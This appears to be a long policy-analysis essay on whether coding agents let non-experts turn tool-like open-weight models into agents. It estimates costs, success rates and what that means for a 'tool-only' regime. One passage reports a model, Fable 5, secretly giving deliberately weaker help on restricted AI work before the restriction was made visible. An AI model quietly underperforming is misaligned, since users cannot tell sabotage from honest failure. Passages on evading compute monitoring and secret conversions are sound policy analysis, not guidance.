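Rank and colleagues assume that an H100 rents for $2.50 to $3 an hour, so the GPU for a ten-hour PostTrainBench run costs at most $25 to $30. The driver model's fees are extra. The paper lists about $420 "per run" for Opus 4.5, which must cover all 28 combinations of base model and test, because the single run described earlier cost $4.62. Dividing by 28 gives fees of about $15 per combination for Opus 4.5, $21 to $27 for Opus 4.6 and at most $1.25 for GPT-5.2 in Codex. One attempt at fine-tuning a small model therefore costs between about $26 and $57.

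Paying more for the driver doesn't guarantee a better model. Qwen3 Max was the most expensive driver, at about $33 per attempt, and the models it produced scored 7.4%, slightly less than the untrained ones.

At these prices, a beginner training a small model can make up for some missing skill by trying repeatedly. The $500 allowance in the trial proposed earlier would cover at least eight attempts. If each had a 30% chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance that at least one of the eight succeeds would be 94% (1 − 0.7⁸). The real figure is probably lower, because coding agents tend to reuse the same method and the beginner also has to recognise which attempt worked.

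### What a larger model costs

Retries cost much more with larger models. In July 2025, Luo, Jain and colleagues released DeepSWE, a coding agent trained from Qwen3-32B using only RL, on 4,500 real programming tasks. After 200 updates, its success rate on SWE-bench Verified rose from 23% to 42.2%. The training took six days on 64 H100s, or 9,216 GPU-hours, compared with 10 for the PostTrainBench run. At the same rental price, that would cost $23,040 to $27,648. A beginner with a 30% chance of success on each run would spend about $83,000 on average to get one DeepSWE-sized run to work.

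Part of the cost comes from the memory that training needs. Models usually store each weight in two bytes, but training every weight by the standard method takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the trainer also keeps a more precise copy of the weight, the latest correction to it and two running averages. An H100 chip has 80 GB of memory, so a model with four billion weights, which needs 64 GB, fits on one chip. A model with 32 billion weights needs 512 GB, or seven chips, and a model with 397 billion needs about 6,350 GB, or 80 chips. LoRA needs far less memory, but RL also needs room for the copy of the model that generates rollouts.

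The largest of these projects can take 20 machines. For a recipe released in September 2026, Mercor, a company that sells training data made by experts, worked with the developers of the RL library SkyRL to train open models for office work in consulting, banking and law. In Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026), the score of a model with 397 billion weights rose from 16.11% to 27.29% on 480 tasks kept out of training. Twelve machines generated rollouts and eight trained the model, which makes 160 GPUs at the usual eight per machine. A model with 35 billion weights needed six machines.

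The table uses the same price of $2.50 to $3 an hour for each project. The costs exclude driver models, failed experiments and the sandboxes where agents act.

| Project | Weights in target model | Hardware | GPU cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One PostTrainBench run | Up to 4 billion | 1 H100 for 10 hours | $25–30 |
| One Singularity-Bench run | 30 billion | 4 GB300s for 12 hours | $120–144 |
| DeepSWE | 32 billion | 64 H100s for 6 days | $23,040–27,648 |
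| Mercor's smaller model | 35 billion | 48 chips | $2,880–3,456 a day |
| Mercor's larger model | 397 billion | 160 chips | $9,600–11,520 a day |

GB300s are newer than H100s and cost more to rent, but even at twice the H100 price, the Singularity-Bench run would cost less than $300. DeepSWE used 192 times as many GPU-hours on a model of similar size. The two projects aren't equivalent, because GLM-4.7-Flash, the model in Singularity-Bench, uses only about three billion of its weights for each token and was already a working agent before training.

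For someone with a few hundred dollars to spend, skill is the main limit when training models with fewer than about 30 billion weights. Around that size, either money or skill can be the limit, depending on the model's design and how much it has to improve. With hundreds of billions of weights, one day of training costs more than most people would spend on a hobby in a year, however good their coding agent is.

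Skill still matters at that size because an expert wastes less money. Before starting the expensive run, Mercor's team checked that the environment worked with hundreds of rollouts at once. They also had the untrained model attempt the tasks, then used coding agents to read the records. Some failures came from missing software packages or from a slideshow tool that returned nothing even when it worked. Fixing such faults raised the smaller model's average reward from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training.

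The team then trained the model repeatedly on only 32 tasks, because a model that can't learn a handful of tasks won't learn thousands. The model struggled with tasks that a program graded by comparing files before and after the attempt. The comparison was faulty, and a better tool made those tasks learnable. A beginner could copy this test for a small fraction of the price of a full run. Mercor also had Claude Code find the fastest training settings overnight, so the coding agent already does some of the specialist's work.

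If one person pays to train an agent and publishes it, others can use it without paying to train their own. Luo and colleagues released DeepSWE's weights, data and code, and Mercor released the weights of its trained models. A beginner who wants an agent for programming or office work can download one of these instead of training anything. A tool-only regime might ban such releases, but it couldn't recall the copies people already have.

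### Tasks to train on

Software projects come with tests, so DeepSWE could draw its tasks from a public collection. Office work has no equivalent, so experts wrote Mercor's 1,928 training tasks, each set in a simulated company with dozens of documents and spreadsheets as well as email and chat. Mercor published the training program but designed it to run on private data, which the company sells.

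Those tasks could easily cost more than the computing. For example, if an expert needs three hours per task and charges $100 an hour, 1,928 tasks would cost about $578,000, enough to pay for Mercor's larger cluster for more than seven weeks.

The tasks also seem to matter more than the details of the training method. In Mercor's tests, the best single change to the method added 3.9 percentage points, while training as a whole added 10 to 12. Mercor sells tasks, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but its results support it.

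The newspaper archive is easier, because the retired teacher is already the expert. Writing 2,000 questions at five minutes each would take the teacher 167 hours. If a model drafted the questions and the teacher spent five minutes checking one in ten, the job would take about 17 hours, though some errors would remain in the unchecked questions. A beginner who wants an agent for a field they don't know would have to pay an expert.

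### What the providers of coding agents forbid

Some companies limit the help that their models give with training other models. Anthropic announced such a limit with Fable 5 in June 2026. Its *System Card* (2026) describes classifiers (small models that sort requests into categories) meant to detect work on frontier language models, such as building systems for the first, text-predicting stage of training, writing software that spreads training over many machines, and designing AI chips. Anthropic is concerned that Fable 5 could help developers with weaker safeguards build powerful AI faster. It expects the classifiers not to affect most AI development and research.

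In the first version, Fable 5 gave deliberately weaker help with such requests without notifying the user. Anthropic estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic (Fortune, 2026). This would be one of the worst faults for a beginner, who could not tell a weakened answer from an honest failure. The research firm SemiAnalysis said the model was degrading its work on GPU software. Fortune (2026) also quoted Jeremy Howard, cofounder of the research group Fast.ai, who argued that the company with the best model should stop using it for frontier AI work and let everyone else use it.

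Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible within two days, but kept it (The Next Web, 2026). In *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) welcomed the change but wanted the company to drop the restriction entirely. In Anthropic's apps, a blocked request now goes to an Opus model, and the user sees which model answered.

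Anthropic currently restricts only a small set of tasks on Fable 5 and 5.1, including software for training across many machines, chip design and low-level code for certain unusual chips, according to its help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*. The classifiers check everything the model reads, including files and search results, so a beginner's coding agent might be blocked because of a file in a training library that the beginner has never opened.

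Anthropic acknowledges in its developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, that harmless machine learning work can trigger this classifier, though it had measured few such mistakes as of September 2026. It charges for requests blocked in this category. Newer Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models also have safety classifiers, and Anthropic sets the safeguards separately for each model.

Most beginners' projects seem to fall outside these limits. Fine-tuning a small model on one chip is far from frontier development, and Opus 5.5 built a complete RL system on four chips in Singularity-Bench. RL across many machines comes closer to the restricted work. The 0.03% estimate is little reassurance for such projects, because it covers all traffic, and most requests have nothing to do with training models.

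Contracts restrict more than the classifiers do. Anthropic's terms forbid using Claude to develop competing models. OpenAI's *Business terms* forbid customers to use its output to develop AI models that compete with its own. The two exceptions are models that mainly sort or classify data, if the customer doesn't distribute them, and fine-tuning through OpenAI's own service. The rule matters for anyone who trains a model to imitate a commercial one. A private assistant for one newspaper's archive hardly competes with ChatGPT, but a general agent like Kjellberg's Ajax might.

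These rules protect the companies' products and slow down rival developers. A tool-only regime would have to stop much smaller jobs, such as a weekend of RL on a published model. Those jobs look like ordinary machine learning work by students and small companies, so a classifier strict enough to catch them would also block many harmless users. Anthropic's narrower rule drew protests even from safety researchers who usually defend the company.

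### Open-weight driver models

All these limits depend on a company controlling access to the driver model, and no company controls access to an open-weight one. The best open-weight drivers now come close to closed ones at fine-tuning. In tests by Gao and colleagues, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash scored 36.36% on PostTrainBench, about the same as the published 36.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

The two scores come from different set-ups, so we can't conclude that they tie. Gao and colleagues gave every agent the AutoTrainess workflows, while the published results come from agents without them. GPT-5.4 scored 26.2% in their tests and 19.0% in the published results, which suggests their set-up can help a model considerably. GPT-5.5 scored about the same in both, with 27.8% in their tests and 27.2% in the published results. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash also ran at its highest reasoning setting, whereas the two GPT models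 ran at medium.

For agentic RL, however, only the commercial drivers clearly improved the target model in Singularity-Bench. A provider's refusal would therefore do little to hinder a beginner's fine-tuning project but could still stop one that depends on agentic RL. Open-weight models are less than a year behind, so refusals may not stop such projects for much longer.

### Training a driver model to train models

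The largest open-weight driver models have hundreds of billions of weights and need many chips to run, but companies rent out access to them. Gao and colleagues showed that a much smaller model can learn the same work by imitation. Their data set, RSI-Dojo, consists of practice jobs for driver models.

Gao and colleagues searched a public collection of AI tests and three years of papers from seven conferences for tasks with usable data, and found 547 candidates. Coding agents fetched the data, installed the scoring programs and checked that they ran, which left 315 tasks. The researchers then removed tasks with unstable scores and tasks that were very easy or very hard for both GPT-5-mini and the base version of Qwen3-4B. To keep only tasks that separate a strong model from a weak one, they also required GPT-5-mini to beat Qwen3-4B by at least ten points. This left 281 tasks.

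Stronger models then carried out these jobs, with a limit of five hours each, while the scaffold recorded their sessions. Gao and colleagues removed sessions that involved cheating or the common faults described earlier, and sessions in which the trained model did not improve. They split the remaining 324 sessions into 1,240 training examples at the points where the scaffold had condensed its history, and trained two Qwen models on these examples with SFT. The table shows how the two models did as drivers on PostTrainBench before and after this training, across the benchmark's 28 combinations of base model and test.

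| Driver model | Score | Completed at least one training job | Improved on the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 7.72 | 10 of 28 | 1 of 28 |
| The same, after training | 16.46 | 24 of 28 | 15 of 28 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 13.08 | 15 of 28 | 11 of 28 |
| The same, after training | 29.95 | 28 of 28 | 26 of 28 |

Untrained base models score about 7.5%, so the smaller driver achieved almost nothing before its training. The larger one learned to check the end-of-text setting, train all the target model's weights and choose suitable data. About 35% of its training rounds improved the target model, compared with 21% for GPT-5.5.

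Choosing the right recordings seems to have mattered a lot. On PostTrainBench-Lite, the shorter version of the benchmark, the larger model scored 53.3 when Gao and colleagues removed both faulty sessions and sessions without improvement, 30.7 when they removed only the faulty ones, and 26.1 when they removed only those without improvement. A session with bad habits can still end in a better model, but a driver trained on it will copy those habits.

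The gain of almost 17 points comes from a fair comparison, because the model ran in the same set-up before and after training. Its rank among other drivers is less certain. Gao and colleagues used a less powerful GPU than the benchmark specifies, and their own models had no web search tool, both of which probably lowered the scores. But they also downloaded data sets in advance, including ones that other agents had used in published runs. That spared the driver much of the search for data and pointed it towards sources that had already been useful. The model narrowly beat GPT-5.5 and GLM-5.2 in this set-up, but it might not under the benchmark's own conditions.

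Repeating the project from the beginning would be expensive. In a sample, 56% of sessions passed the filters, so getting 324 good ones would take about 580 sessions. At up to five hours each, they would use up to about 2,900 GPU-hours, or roughly $7,200 to $8,700 at the H100 price, before paying for the stronger models. But Gao and colleagues have published the data, so other people need to repeat only the final fine-tuning. A driver with 35 billion weights takes up about 70 GB and can just fit on a single H100. Using it instead of a commercial driver in a PostTrainBench run would mean renting one more chip, for at most $30 over the ten hours.

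The trained driver does worse on tasks that its recordings cover poorly. It did poorly on competition mathematics, because few of the recorded attempts at hard mathematics had improved a model. It also did poorly on creative writing, where other agents gain most by having a larger model write the examples. RSI-Dojo also contains no agentic RL. Gao and colleagues name longer agentic projects as the next step, but nobody has yet shown that a driver of this size can learn to run them.

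## How far does this raise the number of people who could succeed?

Lack of skill, money or training tasks can stop a person from turning a released model into an agent, and coding agents mainly supply skill. The number of people they help therefore depends on how many were short of skill alone. For any group, the number who succeed in a year is a product of four factors:

successes = people in the group × share who try × share with enough money × chance of success

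Nobody seems to have published such a calculation for 2025 or 2026. Good data exist only for group sizes, so the other three factors are assumptions, set to fit the success rates and prices described earlier. Success means a gain of at least ten percentage points on unseen tasks, as in the proposed trial. "Before" refers to a world with today's open-weight models, training libraries and chatbots but no coding agents.

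### Who might try

The best count of people who build AI systems covers only the United States. *Identifying the AI Development Workforce* (Rathinam and Kinoshita, 2026) estimates that there were about 519,000 such workers in March 2026. It counts jobs that need specialised knowledge and contribute directly to designing, training, fine-tuning, scaling or deploying AI. Rathinam and Kinoshita trained a classifier to recognise these jobs in advertisements, then multiplied the share of qualifying advertisements in each occupation by the number of people employed in it. An older method from the same research center, which counted everyone in certain occupations, gives nearly 28 million, so the estimate depends far more on the definition than on any counting error. Even the narrow definition includes data engineers and managers who may never have trained a language model.

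SlashData's *There are 47.2 million developers in the world* (2025) puts about 9.5 million of those developers in North America. If AI development jobs are distributed the same way, there are about 2.6 million of them worldwide, rounded here to 2.5 million. No source counts RL specialists, so the estimate assumes they are 1% of this group, or 25,000 people.

*14 software developer trends & insights you need to know* (Georgakopoulos, 2026) reports that there were 48.4 million developers by early 2026. That leaves about 46 million other programmers. Some of them can't write code, because SlashData counts anyone involved in a software project, including people who use only visual tools. The last group is everyone else who uses a computer regularly, assumed here to be a billion people.

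| Group | Size | Share who try in a year (assumed) | People who try |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL specialists | 25,000 (assumed) | 10% | 2,500 |
| Machine learning engineers | 2.5 million (scaled up from Rathinam and Kinoshita) | 1% | 25,000 |
| Other programmers | 46 million (from Georgakopoulos, minus the groups above) | 0.1% | 46,000 |
| Everyone else | 1 billion (assumed) | 0.001% | 10,000 |

We can compare the total of 83,500 people with activity on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing open models. Hugging Face (2026) reported 13 million users and more than two million public models. Constellation Research quotes a later Hugging Face report of 151,448 models derived from Alibaba's Qwen family, with 180 to 210 new ones a day. At that rate, people would publish 66,000 to 77,000 Qwen derivatives in a year.

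The number of repositories is only a rough guide to the number of people, though, because one user can upload dozens. Many repositories are only compressed copies of the original model, and few are agents. On the other hand, many people never publish the models they fine-tune. The comparison suggests that 83,500 attempts a year is possible but perhaps high. Coding agents already do some of this work. A public data set from Hugging Face covers tens of millions of requests by coding agents, which search the site for models, upload data and start training jobs.

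### Three goals and what they cost

The number of people who can afford to succeed depends on what they want to build. A small agent for a single task, such as searching the newspaper archive, needs a model with up to about four billion weights, an estimate based on the $500 budget of the proposed trial. Software for training agents is getting easier to use. *AgentJet* (2026) describes a system that lets a researcher explain a new RL task in plain language. A coding agent then reads the training manuals, downloads or invents the data, and writes a reward function or sets up a language model as the grader. The user needs only a laptop connected to a remote server, but still can't tell from this whether the invented data or the reward is any good.

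A mid-sized general agent, with roughly 10 to 35 billion weights, should handle many kinds of programming or office work. There are published recipes for training one, too. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026) reports that RL alone raised Qwen3.5-9B from 41.8% to 56.4% on SWE-bench Verified, using only about 6,000 training examples. Its developers released the whole data pipeline, including safeguards against reward hacking. But training a model this size is expensive even for professionals. In *LEGO-RL* (2026), researchers trained a model with 35 billion weights to write software, but the cost limited them to one run for each main set-up, so they could not say how much the results vary by chance.

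The budget for the mid-sized agent is $30,000, about the price of one training run as large as DeepSWE's. The Singularity-Bench runs were far cheaper, but they started from a model that was already an agent. A tool-only regime would try to release only models that aren't agents, so DeepSWE's cost seems the better guide.

The third goal is an agent near the frontier, meaning one close to the strongest existing models. In *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026) describe how their company, Surge AI, used RL to improve Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with a trillion weights. They trained it on 1,000 tasks in which the model changed an existing program and hidden tests checked the result, and on 700 terminal tasks with checks written by experts. The reward was the share of checks that passed, or zero if the model broke anything that had worked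 before. Training improved the model's results on five sets of tasks it had not trained on, and also when it ran in two scaffolds not used in training.

Mehta and colleagues already had the staff and the tasks, but an outsider would have to pay for both. If experts need three hours per task at $100 an hour, 1,700 tasks would cost $510,000. Mercor used 160 chips for a model with 397 billion weights, so a model with a trillion weights might need about 400. Those would cost $24,000 to $29,000 a day, or $500,000 to $600,000 for three weeks. A budget of $1.5 million would leave about $400,000 for failed runs and specialists.

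The next table gives the assumed share of people with enough money, including money from an employer or backer, and their chance of success without and with a coding agent.

| Group | Small agent ($500) | Mid-sized agent ($30,000) | Near the frontier ($1.5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RL specialists | 100%; 80% → 90% | 20%; 50% → 70% | 2%; 30% → 40% |
| Machine learning engineers | 80%; 20% → 60% | 4%; 5% → 25% | 0.1%; 30% → 40% |
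| Other programmers | 50%; 5% → 40% | 1%; 0.5% → 10% | 0.005%; 30% → 40% |
| Everyone else | 25%; 0.5% → 20% | 0.5%; 0.05% → 3% | 0.005%; 30% → 40% |

The chances in the last column are the same for every group because someone with $1.5 million can hire specialists, so their own skill hardly matters.

### The sum before and after coding agents

For other programmers and the small agent, the estimate without coding agents is 46 million × 0.1% × 50% × 5%, or 1,150 successes a year. With coding agents, the last factor rises to 40%, which gives 9,200. These are the totals for all four groups.

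| Goal | Successes a year before | Successes a year after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small agent for one task | 7,200 | 24,000 | 3.3 times |
| Mid-sized general agent | 300 | 650 | 2.1 times |
| Agent near the frontier | 23 | 31 | 1.3 times |

Most people who want a small agent can afford one, so what they lacked was skill. With a coding agent, successes among other programmers and everyone else rise from about 1,160 to 9,700, more than eightfold. The total rises by a smaller factor only because trained people were already succeeding. At $30,000, most programmers and almost everyone else can't afford to train an agent, whatever their skill. At $1.5 million, the few who can afford it could already hire skilled people, so a coding agent saves them some salaries and perhaps some failed runs.

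These totals count only people who try. The number who could build a small agent if they tried is estimated to rise 21-fold with coding agents, from about 2.8 million to 60 million. Fifty million of those come from the billion people who can't program. Their assumed 20% chance of success is the least certain figure in the estimate, because nobody has run a trial to measure it. Even if the true chance were 2%, five million people in that group could do it. Coding agents are making the skill common, at least for small models, so a tool-only regime could not rely on it being rare.

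Hiring specialists might be much harder under a ban. *SERA* (2026), the paper on the coding agents that Dettmers and his colleagues trained, says that recent papers on RL for software agents have 12 or more authors on average, though the three it names have 9, 15 and 9. Recruiting a team of that size for an illegal project means finding people who will agree and keep quiet. A coding agent takes no salary and can't report its employer, though the company behind it could if it monitors the work. The gain could be much larger than 1.3 times for a rich person who wants to convert a near-frontier model in secret.

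### Which assumption matters most

The next table recalculates the 24,000 successes for the small agent, changing one input at a time. Unless noted, each change applies to all groups except RL specialists.

| Input | Range tested | Successes a year |
|---|---|---|
| Share who try | A tenth of the assumed share to ten times as much | 4,400 to 219,000 |
| Chance of success with a coding agent | Engineers 30–80%, programmers 10–70%, everyone else 2–50% | 10,600 to 35,600 |
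| Share with enough money | Half the assumed share to everybody | 13,100 to 37,700 |
| Number of RL specialists | 5,000 to 100,000 | 22,200 to 30,700 |
| Size of "everyone else" | 0.5 to 4 billion | 23,700 to 25,500 |

The share of people who try has by far the largest effect on the total. It also has the widest range, because there is the least evidence on it. Coding agents probably raise this share too, since METR's research on task substitution found that people take on work once it becomes easy. If coding agents tripled the number of people who try, not counting RL specialists, the yearly total would reach about 67,000, more than nine times the figure without coding agents.

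The share of people who try also depends on the law and the market. Few people will spend a month and $500 training an agent if they can download a better one for free. If a tool-only regime removed the free agents, more people might try to train their own, and the regime would then have more people to deter.

For the mid-sized agent, the price matters most. Suppose it fell from $30,000 to $5,000, and half of the RL specialists, 20% of the engineers, 10% of the other programmers and 5% of everyone else could then pay. The number of people who could succeed each year would rise from 650 to about 2,600, a fourfold increase and twice the effect of coding agents.

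### How capabilities spread as costs fall

Prices have been falling by that much in about a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) found that the price of running a model to reach a given benchmark score falls by a factor of five to ten each year. Epoch AI's *Capabilities Index* estimates that the training computation developers need for a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If that sixfold reduction also applied to RL on a released model, which nobody has shown, the $30,000 project would cost $5,000 after one year and about $830 after two.

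*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of chips getting cheaper and training methods improving each year. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less, so more people can reach it. One of the paper's examples is an image classifier that cost over $1,000 to train in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a given sum spent on computation buys more performance, so the biggest spenders can also build better models.

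In one analysis, companies that invest heavily to advance the frontier reach a new capability first, followed by firms with moderate budgets, and finally individuals and academics. By then, the leaders have something better. They lose their advantage only if performance reaches a ceiling beyond which improvements no longer help in practice.

The three goals differ in this way. Once the newspaper archive agent answers nearly every question correctly, spending more money on it adds almost nothing, so as costs fall, a retired teacher can eventually have one as good as anyone's. The standard for "near the frontier" keeps rising. An agent as good as today's best will become cheap, but only rich organisations will be able to train one that is close to the best of its own time.

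Pilz and colleagues do not include skill in the formula, though they note that large training runs take talented researchers. Coding agents make this omission less serious. Without one, a beginner who spends $500 gets much less than f(500), and may get nothing. With one, the beginner gets closer to what an engineer would get for the same money. Falling costs also raise f itself, and the two gains multiply. Together they could raise the number of successes at the mid-sized goal from about 300 to 2,600, almost ninefold, within about a year if the price falls as fast as Epoch AI's figure suggests.

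The paper also points out that once a developer releases a model's weights, others can use the model without paying to train it, and nobody can undo the release. For a tool-only regime, its advice to watch the largest spenders works only as long as the dangerous step requires that much money. Watching the companies that rent out GPUs could catch somebody using 400 chips for three weeks, but not somebody using one chip for ten hours.

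Official assessments have mostly treated skill as a limit on misuse. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that many users lack the skill or incentive to remove the safeguards of open-weight models, and that the concern is highly motivated malicious actors. Coding agents weaken the argument about skill but not the one about incentive. The November 2025 update of the *International AI Safety Report 2025* describes research on models that resist harmful fine-tuning, but adds that people with the technical skill to fine-tune can often reverse the protection. A policy that relied on such protections would need them to hold against beginners with coding agents too.

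### Whether one success is enough

A model is a file, so one person who converts a tool-like model into an agent can give it to everybody. If n people try and each succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 999 of every 1,000 attempts fail (p = 0.001), the chance of at least one success is 63% when 1,000 people each try once and 99% when 5,000 do. This is a problem for a regime meant to keep conversions rare. On this view, the number of successes hardly matters once it is above zero, so it makes no difference if coding agents raise it from 7,200 to 24,000.

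Someone who trains a model with LoRA needs to share only the small set of additional weights, which anyone can add to the legal tool-like model. A regime that searched websites for forbidden models would also have to recognise these much smaller files. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that people can spread open-weight models quickly and irreversibly, that no central body can monitor them, and that outsiders have already fine-tuned thousands of them to disable safeguards.

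But someone who succeeds also has to share the result, and most people who broke a ban would have reason to keep quiet. If one success in 1,000 led to publication, the chance of at least one publication in a year would depend on the goal.

| Goal | Before coding agents | After |
|---|---|---|
| Small agent for one task | 99.9% | Almost 100% |
| Mid-sized general agent | 26% | 48% |
| Agent near the frontier | 2.3% | 3.1% |

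Coding agents make no difference in the first row, where somebody would publish anyway, and little difference in the last. They matter in the middle row, where successes are rare enough that doubling them raises the chance that somebody publishes. Even there, the effect shrinks over time. Over five years at constant rates, that chance would be 78% without coding agents and 96% with them.

A shared agent also goes out of date. Hugging Face cites research in which engagement with an open model peaked almost immediately after release and lasted about six weeks on average. If a regime kept allowing better tool-like models, somebody would have to convert each new one, and the chance in the table would apply to each release separately. The number of people able to do the conversion would then matter again, since a large group is more likely to include someone willing to repeat it. A regime could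 respond by targeting the sites and people that distribute converted models, which are easier to find than the people who train them.

### Why shared tools make failures alike

The formula also assumes that people succeed or fail independently of one another. That is roughly true when they work out their own methods, but doubtful when they all type a similar request into the same coding agent. Lim and colleagues found that coding agents tend to start with the same method whatever the task and rarely switch. If an agent's default method can't teach a certain model to plan, it will fail for nearly everyone who uses that agent.

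Suppose there is an 80% chance that the default method can't work on a new tool-like model and a 20% chance that it can. If it can, each user succeeds with probability 0.005. Each user's average chance of success is still 0.001, as before, but the chance that at least one of 5,000 users succeeds is 20% instead of 99%, and adding another million users would not raise it. If the same 5,000 people used five different agents whose defaults succeeded or failed independently, the chance would be 67%. So the variety of methods matters more than the number of users. A beginner who accepts every default adds almost no variety, while an RL specialist who tells the agent to try something unusual adds some.

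Provider restrictions also make many people fail for the same reason. If a company trained its driver model to refuse to convert tool-like models, the refusal would stop all of its inexperienced customers at once, but not people using an open-weight driver.

Correlation also makes successes arrive together. If a company releases a driver whose defaults work, thousands of users can succeed within a week, without a gradual rise beforehand as a warning. The gap between commercial and open-weight drivers in Singularity-Bench suggests how large such a jump can be. A regime that judged the danger by the failures of last year's agents could therefore be badly wrong after a single release. Testing whether each new driver model can convert a tool-like model into an agent, before the driver is released, would be a more reliable guide than counting past incidents.

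### Whether experts are already enough

One could object that this estimate counts the wrong people. RL specialists and machine learning engineers account for 84% of the estimated small-agent successes before coding agents and 60% after. For the mid-sized agent, they account for 93% even with coding agents. Near the frontier, ten teams with a 30% chance each would have a 97% chance of at least one success without coding agents. If one success is enough, experts have long been able to provide it, and any strong tool-like model with public weights should count as an agent.

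If that is right, coding agents don't change the policy much. A regime that allowed the release of strong tool-like weights would already have failed. Under a regime that banned their release, beginners would not be a concern because they could train only older and weaker models.

The reply is convincing if there are no penalties, but less so if the rules are enforced. Most experts have employers, reputations and careers in the field that they could lose by breaking a ban. Suppose a ban deterred 99% of the RL specialists and machine learning engineers but only 90% of the other two groups, who are harder to find and have less to lose. Successes with the small agent would then fall from 24,000 to about 1,100 a year, and people outside the profession would account for 87% of those that remained. Without coding agents, the same ban would leave only about 180 a year. Coding agents would therefore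 raise the number of successes about sixfold with enforcement, compared with 3.3 times without it.

Experts and beginners would also want different things. The few experts who would break a ban may be idealists who believe in open models, and such people are the most likely to publish their agents, so an official who wants to stop publication should worry more about them than about beginners. Beginners would mostly want a personal assistant, so they are the greater concern if the goal is to limit how many agents are in use, published or not.

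### Agents that anyone can download

As of December 2026, a capable agent with public weights is available, so nobody needs to convert a tool-like model to get one. In November, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. The model has 2.8 trillion weights and uses about 104 billion of them for each token. Its developers used RL to train it for long-running agent tasks, coding and financial research, according to TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026). The download page, Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, lists the two commands that install the required software and start the model.

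Kimi K3.1 Pro is a strong agent. *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜* (问舟, 2026), an article for the Chinese news site ITHome, reports that it scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of work in a terminal, against 66.4% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 58.2% for GPT-6 Astra. It also ranked first among open-weight models, and 13th overall, on Agent Arena, a leaderboard based on more than 17,500 real sessions in which people gave agents long tasks.

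Few individuals could run Kimi K3.1 Pro at home. 问舟 puts the weights at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes in a compressed form. The compressed weights alone would fill 18 H100 chips, which together would cost $45 to $54 an hour to rent. Most people would pay for access instead. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million tokens of input and $10 per million of output. The $500 that a beginner might spend on training a small model would buy 100 million tokens of input and 30 million of output from an agent far better than anything they could train. Moonshot could cut off customers it disapproved of, but other companies can host the same weights.

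Smaller agents run on cheaper hardware. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best performance available anywhere reaches consumer hardware within a year. People's Daily's *China's homegrown large models power the global open-source ecosystem* (2026) cites a government figure of more than ten billion downloads for Chinese open models alone. Downloads are a poor measure of how many people have the models, since automated systems download the same ones repeatedly, but the total shows that no government could collect the copies.

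Open agents trail closed ones. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by the British and American government institutes that test AI, found Kimi K3, the predecessor of K3.1 Pro, well below the newest closed models at cyberattack tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports the British institute's estimate that open models are four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten at the start of 2025. The gap also changes in the way Pilz and colleagues would expect. When Kimi K3.1 Pro appeared in October, it was three points behind the leader on the Artificial Analysis index, a combined score of several tests, according to Willison. By early December it trailed the top closed models by 11 to 12 points, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), presumably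 because newer closed models had come out.

While such releases continue, letting beginners train agents adds little to what the public can already do. It mostly adds agents for jobs that companies have ignored, like the newspaper archive, and those agents are the least worrying. Someone who wants to do harm with a general agent will do better with Kimi K3.1 Pro than with a four-billion-parameter model trained over a weekend.

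The ability to convert tool-like models into agents matters more if open agent releases stop. If a tool-only regime took effect worldwide in 2027, Kimi K3.1 Pro and its contemporaries would remain in circulation as the strongest open agents. At first, converting a newly released tool-like model would be worthwhile only if the result beat them. As tool-like models improved, the gap between the agents people could download and those they could make by conversion would grow every year. The number of people with access to an up-to-date agent outside the rules would then be close to the number who could do the conversion.

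Those people would also have better tools than people have today. They could use the old open agents as unrestricted driver models and as teachers for new models to imitate. A regime that started before strong open agents existed would have prevented both uses. One that starts now could still limit how much the next generation of open agents improves. It could keep the weights of strong tool-like models private, or release only those that remain poor agents after a skilled team has trained them for several weeks.
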